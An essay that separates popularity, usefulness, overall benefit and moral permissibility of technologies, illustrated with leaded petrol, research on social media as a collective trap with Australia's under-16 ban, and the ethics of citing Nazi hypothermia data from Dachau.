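# Whether a technology's usefulness can be separated from the ethical case against using it

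## The four questions: popular, useful, good overall, permissible

People who argue about a technology make claims of two kinds. Some claims concern what the technology does: it works, it saves time, millions of people rely on it. Others concern whether using it is right: it hurts bystanders, say, or it rewards somebody's crime. Disputes over social media, genetically modified crops, facial recognition and generative AI contain plenty of both, and people often answer a claim of one kind with a claim of the other. A critic says that a product is wrong to use and hears back that it has a billion users. A defender says that it is useful and hears back that it can't be, because it is wrong. Whether anyone can separate a technology's usefulness from the moral case against it depends on what each side is asserting, and there are at least four things that might be at issue:

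1. Is it popular? Do many people choose it, whatever their reasons and whatever it does for them?
2. Is it useful to its users? Does it help the people who use it to do what they want to do, compared with the next best way of doing it?
3. Is it good overall? Do its benefits to everyone affected exceed its harms to everyone affected?
4. Is it permissible? Does a given person do no wrong by using it in a given situation?

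Showing that a technology is popular does not by itself show that it is useful. Nor does showing that it is useful establish that it is good overall, or showing that it is good overall establish that using it is permissible. Each inference needs an extra premise, which people usually leave out in ordinary argument.

### The missing premises

Inferring that a technology is useful because it is popular requires assuming that what people choose tends to make them better off. Economists call this inference revealed preference, and it is reasonably reliable for goods like bread or shoes. It is less reliable when buyers do not know what they are buying, and it provides almost no evidence of usefulness when every shop stocks the same thing.

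Calling a useful technology good overall assumes that its benefits to users outweigh its harm to other people. Harms and benefits to people who did not choose to use the technology are called externalities, and factory smoke is the usual example. *Ethical principles for assessing new technologies*, an essay on how to judge technologies in general, separates the test of whether a technology serves some human good from the test of whether its effects across a population are fair, and a technology can easily pass one and fail the other.

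The last step, from good overall to permissible, assumes that whatever is good overall may be done. Many people accept this until they meet a case in which the good comes from wronging somebody. The reverse inference is also doubtful, since something can be bad overall without every user of it doing wrong. Common sense allows people to pursue their own projects even when another course would do more good from an impartial point of view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory*, but it does not allow them to sacrifice someone else's well-being for those projects.

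Evidence can support or undermine the claim that people's choices reflect their welfare, and the claim that benefits outweigh harm to others, at least among people who agree on what counts as a benefit. The claim that whatever is good overall is permissible is entirely moral, so no measurement will settle it.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals describe God or human affairs using "is", then switch without warning to "ought". Since "ought" expresses something new, the writer owes the reader a reason for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* summarizes the point as saying that nobody can simply deduce a statement of moral obligation from statements of fact. Philosophers often call this Hume's Law, although *Hume on practical reasoning* notes that the reading of Hume's passage is controversial.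 Whichever reading is correct, a moral conclusion needs a moral premise. "It works" does not show that using a technology is right without a premise such as "people may use whatever works", which most people would want to amend. Nor does "it is wrong" show that a technology fails to work, so a critic who objects to its use on moral grounds does not need to argue that it fails.

Facts still matter a great deal under this rule. Lead in exhaust damages children's brains, and that fact becomes an objection with only a modest moral premise about damaging children's brains. Engineers also move from facts to advice in their daily work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* treats how a device works as purely descriptive. Once someone uses that knowledge to advise a person with a goal to use the device, the issue becomes normative, meaning it concerns what to do.

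### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol illustrates all four questions well because it did what its makers promised, and its best-known opponents did not deny this.

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, then lights it with a spark. The more it compresses the mixture, the more work it gets from each gallon. Ordinary American petrol in the 1920s could not take much compression. Under full load, such as on a hill, the mixture burned sixty or seventy times faster than it should, lost its heat to the cylinder walls and made a hammering noise called knock. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, and his colleague Thomas Midgley looked for a fuel additive that would stop it. Iodine worked at a concentration of about 3 per cent and aniline at about 2 per cent, but nobody could get enough of either. The team then tried tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound that dissolves in petrol,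 and found that one-thirteenth of 1 per cent was enough.

Kettering told this story in Washington on 20 May 1925, at a conference that the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, had called to decide whether the additive endangered public health. Workers who made it had been dying, several of them in fits of violent insanity, and the manufacturers had suspended sales. In the verbatim record, the United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), speakers mix up the four questions in nearly every possible way, though a few keep them separate.

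Frank Howard spoke for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had formed to sell the additive. He reminded the audience that industrial civilisation depended on cars and oil, and said that years of research had produced an "apparent gift of God" that would make a gallon of petrol go perhaps 50 per cent further. He argued that giving it up out of fear would be an unheard-of blunder and that the decision should rest on facts. But the 50 per cent gain was no more a fact in 1925 than the hazard was, because it depended on high-compression cars that manufacturers had yet to put into production. Howard half conceded this, but he still presented the choice as one between a benefit and a fear, when the benefit was only hoped for.

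Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, did not dispute what Kettering had told the conference about the merits of lead in engines. "I am simply trying to show that there is another side", he said. From measurements of exhaust gas in New York, he estimated that a person who spent ten hours in heavy traffic would breathe in about half a milligram of lead, and a garage worker about two and a half milligrams. Toxicologists of the time expected one milligram a day to cause distinct poisoning. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, known for her studies of poisons in factories, added that lead works slowly and builds up in the body, so victims and their doctors tend to miss it. She thought an employer might control it inside a plant, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?"

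Hamilton also refused to believe that lead was the only cure for knock, and she asked the chemists to find another. She had a wartime precedent. In 1916 the British were covering their fighter planes with a varnish whose solvent gave about 92 workers jaundice and killed 12 of them. British chemists found a substitute by 1917.

#### Popular with whom, and why

Measured by sales, leaded petrol was extremely popular. It had 90 per cent of the American market between 1930 and 1976, according to *Ethyl*, Kovarik's (2005) history of the additive. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from April 1925 in which Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be burning leaded petrol by the time anybody noticed.

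The sales do not establish that leaded petrol made motorists better off. Kovarik reports that drivers liked the extra power. But the brand name, Ethyl, did not mention the lead and could be confused with ethyl alcohol, a rival additive. Once nearly every pump sold leaded fuel, a purchase showed only that the buyer wanted petrol.

Commander E. E. Wilson of the US Navy, who defended leaded petrol at the 1925 conference, said his men had disliked two other special fuels so much that the Navy withdrew them. Those fuels smelled bad. Leaded petrol did not, and the same men spilled it on themselves carelessly and had to be made to wash. Wilson took their ease as a sign of safety, since he thought men would object at once to a fluid they believed was dangerous. But their choices tracked smell, and Henderson had explained earlier that afternoon why a lack of objection did not show that a substance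 was safe. He said hydrogen sulphide is as toxic as cyanide yet seldom kills laboratory workers, because the stench drives them out of the room.

#### Useful compared with what, and for whom

Leaded petrol was obviously more useful to drivers than petrol that made their engines knock, but in 1925 there were other ways to prevent knock. Kettering said at the conference that alcohols and aromatic compounds such as benzol (now called benzene) allowed high compression without knocking, though he added that his team could not get the same result from the ordinary petrol that made up most of the supply. Midgley told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that lead was the only material available. Kovarik compares this with a 1922 paper in which Midgley wrote that engineers already knew alcohol and benzene reduced knock. Blending 10 to 20 per cent ethyl alcohol into petrol matched the effect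 of lead, and a Commerce Department report published a week before the conference listed some two dozen countries that routinely used alcohol in fuel. A few months after the conference, Howard wrote to Kettering that benzol blends resisted knock as well as leaded petrol or better.

Lead's advantage over these was mostly money. The lead for a gallon of petrol cost about a penny. The Ford Motor Company, which competed with General Motors and so was not neutral, reported that alcohol cost between 10 and 20 cents a gallon to produce. On those figures the alcohol in a gallon of 10 per cent blend would have cost a cent or two, less the price of the petrol it displaced. Supply may have been the harder problem. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of petrol in 1925, and a tenth of that is 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol a year. Still, lead's benefit to a motorist should be measured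 against a benzol or alcohol blend, and by that measure it looks like pennies a gallon. Howard's 50 per cent was the gap between leaded petrol in a redesigned engine and plain petrol in an old one, and a good alcohol blend could have provided most of that gain too.

To call a technology useful, we also have to say for whom. Lead was very useful to the Ethyl partners. Midgley calculated in 1923 that it could take a fifth of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Wilson called leaded fuel the only satisfactory fuel available for naval aviators, who cared about every pound of fuel and had already rejected the smelly alternatives. Piston-engined aircraft still commonly burn leaded fuel.

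#### Good overall

For a long time nobody outside the industry had the evidence to say. Cumming's committee of medical experts, appointed after the conference, reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. According to Kovarik, one member's estimate of street exposure rested on an Ethyl laboratory test in which most of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine, and independent measurements in the 1960s found far higher levels. The committee warned that wider use and longer exposure might reveal chronic disease, and asked the government to keep investigating. Instead, independent research stalled for forty years. Ethyl's medical director, Robert Kehoe, led most of the research and held that the body could cope with lead below a threshold.

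The benefits of leaded petrol could not outweigh its harms. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, lists lost IQ and attention disorders among the effects in children, and high blood pressure, kidney disease, stroke and early death among those in adults. It identifies no safe level. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) calculated that 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had, as small children, more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which doctors then became concerned. They estimated the total loss at 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person and 5.9 for people born between 1966 and 1970. These figures come from a model that used petrol sales to infer exposure before 1976, when no national blood survey existed, and they include lead from every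 source, such as paint and pipes. But petrol was the dominant source for most of the period, and the estimates would have to be enormously wrong for a benefit of pennies a gallon to outweigh the harm.

The same researchers later estimated that lead exposure had increased depression and anxiety in the country. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) reports that Aaron Reuben compared the typical case to a low-grade fever, which nobody sees a doctor about but which makes everything slightly harder. Such harm hardly affects which fuel people choose. It is also an externality, because every child along the road breathed the lead from petrol that drivers had bought.

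By the 1980s most rich countries had banned leaded petrol for cars. Poorer ones took longer. In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign against it, 117 countries still used it, and the last filling stations to sell it, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) credits the ban with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths and saving $2.45 trillion a year. UN News' *Phase-out of leaded petrol brings huge health and cost benefits* gives nearly identical figures, which it takes from a study at California State University. That study also estimates that the phase-out averted some 58 million crimes, an effect that takes extensive modelling to estimate. The exact totals therefore deserve some caution, but the phase-out was clearly beneficial.

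### Weighing and constraints

If lead had done more good than harm, it might still not have been permissible. That depends on which of two ways we use to decide what is permissible.

One way to choose between options is to weigh the benefits and harms to everyone affected and pick the option with the best balance. On this approach, a large enough benefit can in principle outweigh any harm. A constraint instead rules out certain acts in advance, even when their benefits outweigh their harms. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, describe constraints as restrictions that may require someone not to maximise the good. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* also uses, is the rule against killing the innocent even when killing them would have good consequences. Some philosophers hold such rules to be absolute, while others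 allow exceptions only to avert something like a catastrophe.

Both ways of thinking appeared in 1925. A scientist from the Bureau of Standards admitted that nobody enjoys setting one man's life against a nation's, but he recommended an inquiry into both the harms and the benefits, which is weighing. A. L. Berres of the American Federation of Labor told the conference that his members opposed any progress that seriously injured people, but would welcome the additive if someone found a way to use it without injury. His position is close to a constraint. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau answered Howard that the additive was no gift of God when it killed 11 men and poisoned 149. She may have been counting those harms against the benefits, or she may have meant that no benefit could justify them. To find out, one would have to ask her whether doubling the benefit would change her mind.

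Weighing costs against benefits can count against an industry. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) did this for leaded gasoline in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, written for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In a review of fifteen of the agency's cost-benefit studies, EPA (2018) identified the recommendation to eliminate lead from motor fuels as the one that raised net benefits most, by $6.7 billion. Moral constraints raise a different difficulty, because it is hard to say where they stop. Francis Patterson, Pennsylvania's head of industrial hygiene, pointed out in 1925 that lead paint and lead batteries poisoned people too, and asked why anyone who banned one lead trade would spare the rest.

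Judging the product as a whole by either method does not settle what a particular person may do. A nurse in 1965 might have driven to a night shift on leaded petrol because the filling station sold nothing else. The product was bad overall, and her tankful added a trace of lead to the street, but it is hard to believe that she did wrong. Howard had a choice that she did not. He was writing to Kettering about benzol in the same year that he called lead a gift of God.

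## TikTok and Instagram: popular products that many users wish did not exist

Nobody has to use Instagram, whereas drivers in 1950 bought leaded petrol because the pump offered little else. Instagram is free, anyone can delete it in a minute, and there are plenty of other ways to spend an evening. Yet *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.24 billion people used social media in late 2025, typically for more than two hours a day. If popularity is ever good evidence that a product benefits its users, it should be in this case.

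The argument for treating a product's popularity as evidence that it benefits users is revealed preference, which infers benefit from choice. It doesn't require an expert to judge anyone's life, or trust in what people tell pollsters. But a person's choice shows what is good for her only if she knows what she is choosing, acts on her own aims rather than a passing urge, and has the alternatives that matter to her. With social media, the last two conditions are the doubtful ones.

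Because a free app has no price, economists estimate its value by asking how much they would have to pay someone to give it up. A person who refuses $40 to go without an app for a month but accepts $60 values the month at about $50. Her consumer surplus is that value minus whatever she pays for the app. An experiment published in 2020 found a median value of $100 for Facebook among people who had answered Facebook ads. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports estimates from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year for a single platform across the United States.

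Those sums don't account for another alternative to using Facebook, a world where nobody has it, which no one can buy. They would be hard to argue with if the only alternative were giving it up while everyone else stayed.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth worked out how to put a value on that second alternative. Their article, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, appeared in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025.

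They write X for the share of other people who use a product and p for its price. A person's utility, meaning how well off she is by her own standards, is u(1, X) if she uses the product and u(0, X) if she doesn't. They set utility at zero for a world in which nobody uses it. A user then has two surpluses:

- Individual surplus = u(1, X) − p − u(0, X)
- Surplus from the product's existence = u(1, X) − p

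The first compares using the product with going without it while others use it. The second compares using it with a world where it doesn't exist. Earlier researchers had mostly treated the two as the same because they assumed that u(0, X) is zero, meaning that people who don't use a product lose nothing when others do. That assumption is fair for toothpaste but poor for an app people use to arrange parties, since non-users can miss the invitations.

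The payment a user would want for quitting Instagram doesn't show whether she is better off because it exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student's utility in dollars would be −20 as an Instagram user and −70 as the only person she knows without it. Instagram is free, so her individual surplus is −20 − 0 − (−70) = +50. An economist who offered her money to quit would conclude that Instagram does her $50 worth of good, but its existence makes her $20 worse off. Now suppose her roommate would be at +30 as a user and −20 without it. The roommate's individual surplus is also +50, and she would ask for the same payment, but Instagram's existence makes her $30 better off.

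The first student is in a collective trap because she has reason to use the product while others use it, but would prefer that it did not exist. In the article's terms, her first surplus is positive and her second is negative. She is choosing sensibly from poor options, and need not be weak-willed or badly informed to do so.

This harm to non-users is an externality, but it works differently from lead in the air. In *Non-User Externalities*, Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026) point out that people harmed by pollution cannot reduce the harm by buying the product that causes it. Buying petrol did not protect a family's child from exhaust, but a student who feels left out of Instagram can fix that by signing up, which leaves the remaining non-users slightly more isolated. Because the harm brings in new users, companies have an odd incentive to make life without the product worse. Bursztyn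 and colleagues mention that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without accounts.

### The campus experiment

Bursztyn and his co-authors recruited American college students online in the summer of 2023. Their final samples held 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users, and 272 users of map apps for comparison. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) set out the procedure in a late draft of the same article. It asked each user three main things:

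1. What payment would you need to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else carries on?
2. What payment would you need if we had also asked the other participating students at your university to deactivate, for money?
3. Would you rather that all participating students at your university, including you, deactivated, or that everyone carried on? How much money would change your mind?

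People exaggerate when their answers have no consequences, so the researchers attached money to the answers. In the first step, a student responded to a series of yes-or-no offers that narrowed her price for quitting to a $20 range. A computer would then draw a random offer for one student at each university. If the offer was above her price, she would get the full amount for quitting. If it was below, there would be no deal. Since the computer set the payment, overstating her price could not earn her more and could only lose her a deal she would have liked.

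In the third step, one student picked at random would decide for everybody, and the researchers would pay each of the others just enough to make quitting worth it. If a student chose to shut the platform down for no payment, the researchers then offered her money to keep it. If she still chose the shutdown when offered $60, she was giving up $60 to be rid of the platform. If she later sneaked back on, the researchers would call off the whole deactivation and she would get nothing.

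The published results, as Bursztyn and colleagues restate them, are these:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users require to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they require when others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average payment users would give up to have everyone quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay to have everyone quit | 60% | 46% |
| Share of non-users who would pay to have everyone quit | 83% | 56% |

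By the usual measure, four weeks of TikTok are worth $55 to the average user in the sample, but they leave her $24 worse off than she would be on a campus without TikTok. Not everyone who would pay for a shutdown is trapped, since 8 per cent of TikTok users and 14 per cent of Instagram users would have quit alone for nothing. Even if all of them also wanted a shutdown, 52 per cent of the TikTok users and 32 per cent of the Instagram users would still be trapped.

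The researchers asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they stayed on it. On Instagram, 76 per cent gave answers about missing out, such as being "completely out of the loop", and 11 per cent mentioned addiction. On TikTok the figures were 40 and 33 per cent.

### How much weight the figures can bear

The participants were self-selected. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users who began the survey were willing to join a deactivation study, and those who refused presumably like the platforms more. The researchers asked the Instagram users who refused a hypothetical question, and 39 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 per cent, which is still remarkable for a product that people use daily and can leave at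 will. The sample was also young and mostly female, so it provides no direct evidence about, for example, a 50-year-old who uses Facebook to sell furniture.

A bigger worry is that the mass deactivation never took place. The researchers told students that they would run it at any university where they recruited more than two-thirds of the students, but the survey company's panel included only about 7 per cent of undergraduates at the colleges involved. The researchers concede that their wording came close to deception. They checked whether students believed it, and the average student in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching two-thirds at 45 per cent. Students who thought it more likely were no more favourable to the platform. This reduces the worry, but each student's choice had only a tiny chance of deciding the outcome, and someone who expects her choice to have no effect may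 use it to express an appealing opinion, such as "I'd get rid of it for everyone".

To test whether the students simply disliked phones or big technology companies, the researchers ran the same procedure on Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze. The value of map apps also fell between the first step and the third, but it stayed well above zero, and Instagram's fell significantly further. Only 5 per cent of respondents would rather live in a world without map apps. So the procedure doesn't make every product look unwanted. The procedure is imperfect, though. When asked to rank three scenarios, a quarter of the maps group put everyone quitting maps first, which is hard to take at face value. Some of the hostility to Instagram is probably just grumbling too.

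Results also differed between the two platforms. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay to have everyone quit for four weeks, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46 per cent would pay and 57 per cent would prefer a world without it. In the 2024 draft, the median Instagram user valued the platform's existence at $10, even though the average was negative. The experiment is good evidence that a large minority of student users are in a trap, but much weaker evidence that the average user loses, especially on Instagram, where the average loss is $6.

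### What happens to people who quit

Other economists have paid people to stop using social media and then asked how they felt. Allcott and colleagues summarise two such experiments. In a 2020 study, four weeks without Facebook raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In a 2025 study, five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised well-being by about 0.05. An improvement of 0.09 would move a person from the median to about the 54th percentile. This is small, but it is 25 to 40 per cent of the improvement from psychological treatments such as self-help therapy.

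These results do not fit the trap explanation well. The student in the example drops from −20 to −70 if she quits alone, but the real volunteers felt slightly better on average after quitting while most other people stayed. They may care about more than mood, since a person can be calmer and still regret missing a friend's news. Or people may overestimate what they will miss. Among Instagram users who wanted a world without it, 38 per cent said they would feel left out if they alone quit, but 35 per cent expected not to mind and 18 per cent expected to benefit. Bursztyn and his co-authors allow that misperception may be part of the explanation, in which case some users could quit alone without being worse off.

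The other weakness of revealed preference is that people act on passing urges. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that logged their screen time. They offered one group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments stopped it was still 12 minutes a day below that of the comparison group, a sign that use is partly habit. Another group received only a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Eighty-nine per cent used it, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

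The three economists estimated from these responses that people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on social media, a 31 per cent reduction, if they had no trouble with self-control. The estimated reduction was under 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The sample was not representative, and the data predate most short-form video.

People can use something too much and still gain from it, as the same economists stress. They estimate that poor self-control costs users across the United States about $20 billion a year, well below even the lowest estimate of what one platform is worth to its users. But estimates of a platform's worth generally come from paying people to quit while others stay, and a collective trap inflates those estimates.

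### From a trap to a joint limit

Suppose the student at −20 concludes that Instagram is bad for people like her. If she quits alone, she falls to −70 and hardly anyone else gains, setting aside whether one person's abstention matters. If everyone she knows quits, she rises to 0. Because of this trap, she has good reason to support a joint limit but very little reason to leave by herself. She can also campaign against Instagram on Instagram without being inconsistent, although people who do this are often called hypocrites.

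Her roommate would lose 30 from the same limit. Between the two of them, a shutdown does more harm than good, so the existence of trapped users alone cannot justify one without adding up the gains and losses. On these campuses, the total favours a shutdown fairly clearly for TikTok and only narrowly for Instagram. The researchers in the experiment would have compensated the roommate for her loss, which a law would not do.

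A joint limit may also be hard to keep. In the second step, about 70 per cent of users still wanted money to quit, even when the researchers had asked their fellow students to quit as well. If people feel that way, most would be tempted to return once the others had left, and an agreement without enforcement would fail. The researchers suspect this too, but the platform in their scenario was far from empty, because the rest of the world would still have been posting.

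#### Australia's account ban

Australia has used the law to try to get children off social media together. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty, but companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, a maximum the government plans to double, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

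The main official evidence so far is *Early days, early insights* (2026), for which eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and about three months into it. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, but the share using such a platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Half of those who still had accounts said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most reported little or no change in their well-being. The share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent.

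Smaller studies also suggest that the ban has had little effect. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that a study in the *British Medical Journal*, which followed 408 adolescents, found more than 85 per cent of under-16s still on restricted platforms after three months. The newest study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in December 2026, surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or opened at least one, and their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in 2024.

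Bursztyn and several new co-authors, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, treat the ban as a test of users leaving together. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 835 Australian teenagers four months after the ban began. About one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied. Teenagers said they would need roughly two-thirds of their peers to stop before they did, and they saw those who complied as less popular. The paper concluded that compliance was more likely to shrink than to grow. The revised version has a milder title, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, and the milder conclusion that compliance may be difficult to sustain.

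If the teenagers are right about themselves, their problem is easier to solve than the American students' seemed to be. They would stop if enough others did, so a limit might hold without much policing once it reached two-thirds of them. But they are predicting their own behaviour in a situation none of them has been in.

The Australian government defended the ban by comparing it to minimum drinking age laws, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Teenagers break those laws too, and few people want to repeal them. But social media is a trap because the benefit of leaving depends on how many others leave. If a drinking law keeps only a quarter of teenagers sober, that quarter still gets most of the benefit, whereas a quarter who leave social media may get little except exclusion.

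For the same reason, the flat well-being figures don't show that joint exit is useless, because no joint exit has happened. In the official survey, the share of children who agreed that those without social media are missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent. This is one faint sign that the trap is loosening, though months of publicity about the ban could also explain it. Even a real joint exit might bring only modest benefits. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that overviews of the research have found only small associations between social media use and adolescent mental health.

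#### The reply from consumer sovereignty

Defenders of the platforms can appeal to consumer sovereignty, the principle that people are the best judges of their own good and that nobody should overrule their choices. On this view, economists who tell a student that her favourite app makes her worse off are being paternalistic, even if they have equations to support the claim.

This reply has some force against the self-control evidence, although the people in that experiment set their own limits and offered to pay for them. It mostly fails against the trap, because the researchers in the campus experiment asked for the students' judgement rather than overruling it. They asked about an option that the market never offers, and many students judged that they would be better off without the product. Anyone who trusts people's preferences about using Instagram needs a reason to ignore their preferences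 about whether it should exist.

Users' wish that Instagram did not exist is partly about what other people do. A man who would pay to stop his neighbours' parties because they never invite him has a real preference, but his neighbours do not wrong him by holding them. Likewise, a student who posts holiday photographs does not wrong the person who feels a little more excluded as a result. So the fact that many users wish Instagram did not exist does little to show that using it is wrong. It is a stronger objection to a company that deliberately makes staying away unpleasant, because the company is then worsening people's alternatives in order to sell to them. Courts have begun to look at platform design, though on grounds of addiction. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

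Consumer sovereignty is weakest for children, whose choices parents and legislatures often overrule. But the evidence for the trap comes from students aged 18 and over, and adults' choices are the hardest to justify overruling. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that broad bans for adults make sense, because many users benefit, and they lean towards design rules, warning labels and perhaps moderate taxes. They also favour voluntary schemes for quitting together. Some of them have a commercial interest in such schemes because they founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media.

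Someone who takes consumer sovereignty seriously should not object to schemes like Wait Until 8th, which Allcott and colleagues describe. American parents have run it since 2017, and more than 145,000 families have pledged not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. A pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the first to go without one.

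## Nazi hypothermia data and the Pernkopf atlas: useful results of a crime

Leaded petrol harms people who breathe the exhaust, and Instagram leaves some students worse off than if it did not exist. These are objections to what a product does, but people also object to how something was obtained. A doctor may refuse to use a medical finding because the researchers killed people to get it, even though reading it today injures nobody and might help a patient.

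### The Dachau experiments

German airmen who came down in the North Sea during the Second World War rarely survived more than an hour or two, and some died of cold after a ship had picked them up. The air force wanted to know how long a man could survive in such water and how to warm him afterwards. In August 1942, with the backing of SS chief Heinrich Himmler, the doctors Holzlöhner, Finke and Rascher began experimenting on prisoners in the Dachau concentration camp to answer these questions.

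In *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, the American physiologist Robert Pozos describes how the doctors filled a tank with water at 2 to 12°C and made prisoners get in, some in flying gear and some naked. Staff recorded the prisoners' temperature, heartbeat and blood chemistry. Prisoners spent up to three hours in the tank, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Medical Experiments*. The doctors then tried to revive them with hot baths, blankets, massage and the body heat of women prisoners, whom Sigmund Rascher forced to lie naked against them. Nobody knows how many people died. An American army report recorded at least 13 deaths in 107 experiments, but Rascher's assistant spoke of 280 to 300 subjects and 80 to 90 deaths.

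The Dachau doctors found that hot baths worked best, and that body temperature keeps falling for a while after a person leaves the water, which explained the deaths on board ship. But a Russian scientist had already shown in 1894 that fast rewarming saved more animals, and Georg Weltz, who ran an air force medical institute in Munich, had shown the same in guinea pigs. Pozos thinks the doctors could have learned most of the rest by cooling air force volunteers by two or three degrees, with no risk to their lives. So even in 1942, the killing added little that safer experiments could not have shown, apart from information about what happens close to death.

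Leo Alexander, a US Army doctor, tracked down the records in 1945 and was at first impressed. NOVA Online's *Holocaust on Trial* quotes his recommendation that American air-sea rescue services adopt the hot bath at once. Scientists then cited his report for decades in work on cold exposure and on heart surgery, where surgeons deliberately cooled patients. Hayadan's *Donors know whether they have scientific value* reports 45 citations. Many readers would not have known where the data came from, because the references named only an obscure series of intelligence documents.

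Pozos brought the matter to public attention. He ran a hypothermia laboratory at the University of Minnesota and had put hundreds of volunteers in ice water, but he never let anyone's temperature fall below 35°C. The ethicist Arthur Caplan recalls in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?* (2021) that Pozos asked him in 1988 for an opinion on using the Dachau results. Pozos wanted to publish Alexander's report with his own commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the journal's editor, Arnold Relman, refused.

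John Hayward, a biologist at the University of Victoria in Canada, had already used the data. He tested survival suits for people who work on cold seas, and he used the Dachau cooling curve to estimate how long a suit would protect someone near death. He said he did not want to use it, but "there is no other and will be no other in an ethical world". The lawyer Baruch Cohen, in *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments*, reports that Hayward trusted the curve because its nearly straight line matched what he saw at milder temperatures.

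Hayward's reason is serious, but the curve may not suit every purpose he had in mind. The prisoners were starving, and emaciated people cool faster, so the curve probably understates how long a well-fed sailor would survive. That error would only make a suit designer cautious, but a rescue service that relied on the same curve might call off a search while the sailor was still alive.

### Declaring the data worthless

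Caplan points out that if the Dachau data were useless, nobody would have to decide whether to use them, and this gives people a motive to call them useless. Relman said the Nazi experiments were such a gross violation of human standards that they were "not to be trusted at all". Cohen reports a similar argument by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who had found that ethically sound experiments on people were also scientifically sound, and concluded that the Nazi ones must be invalid. That conclusion doesn't follow, because unethical experiments could be scientifically sound even if all ethical ones are.

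In *Nazi Science*, the Harvard surgeon Robert Berger (1990) took the better approach of examining the records. His review, which Relman's journal published that May, found critical shortcomings in the scientific content and credibility of the Dachau work. In Pozos's summary, Berger argued that the experiments were badly designed, the data were shoddy, and Rascher was a murderer whose work mostly could not be trusted. Caplan also cites the review in connection with the complaint that sick, starving and stressed subjects yield little of scientific value.

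Rascher's official report to Himmler gave the time to death as 53 to 100 minutes. According to Cohen, Alexander found times from 80 minutes to five or six hours in Rascher's own laboratory notes, and decided that parts of the data were not dependable after all. The lethal temperature is just as doubtful. Pozos gives the Dachau figure as 24.2 to 25.7°C, but the wartime table of deaths he reproduces lists no body temperature below 25.7°C and one of 29.2°C. Using the data to estimate survival near the point of death, as Hayward did, depends on knowing which figures are right.

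Rascher was also a proven fraud in his private life. According to the Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte, his wife pretended to have given birth to sons she had acquired illegally, including one she had arranged to have kidnapped from Munich railway station. The SS killed Rascher and his wife in 1945. Pozos also mentions an allegation that Himmler had discovered Rascher falsifying data on another project. This does not prove that he made up temperatures at Dachau, but it is a good reason not to take his word for them.

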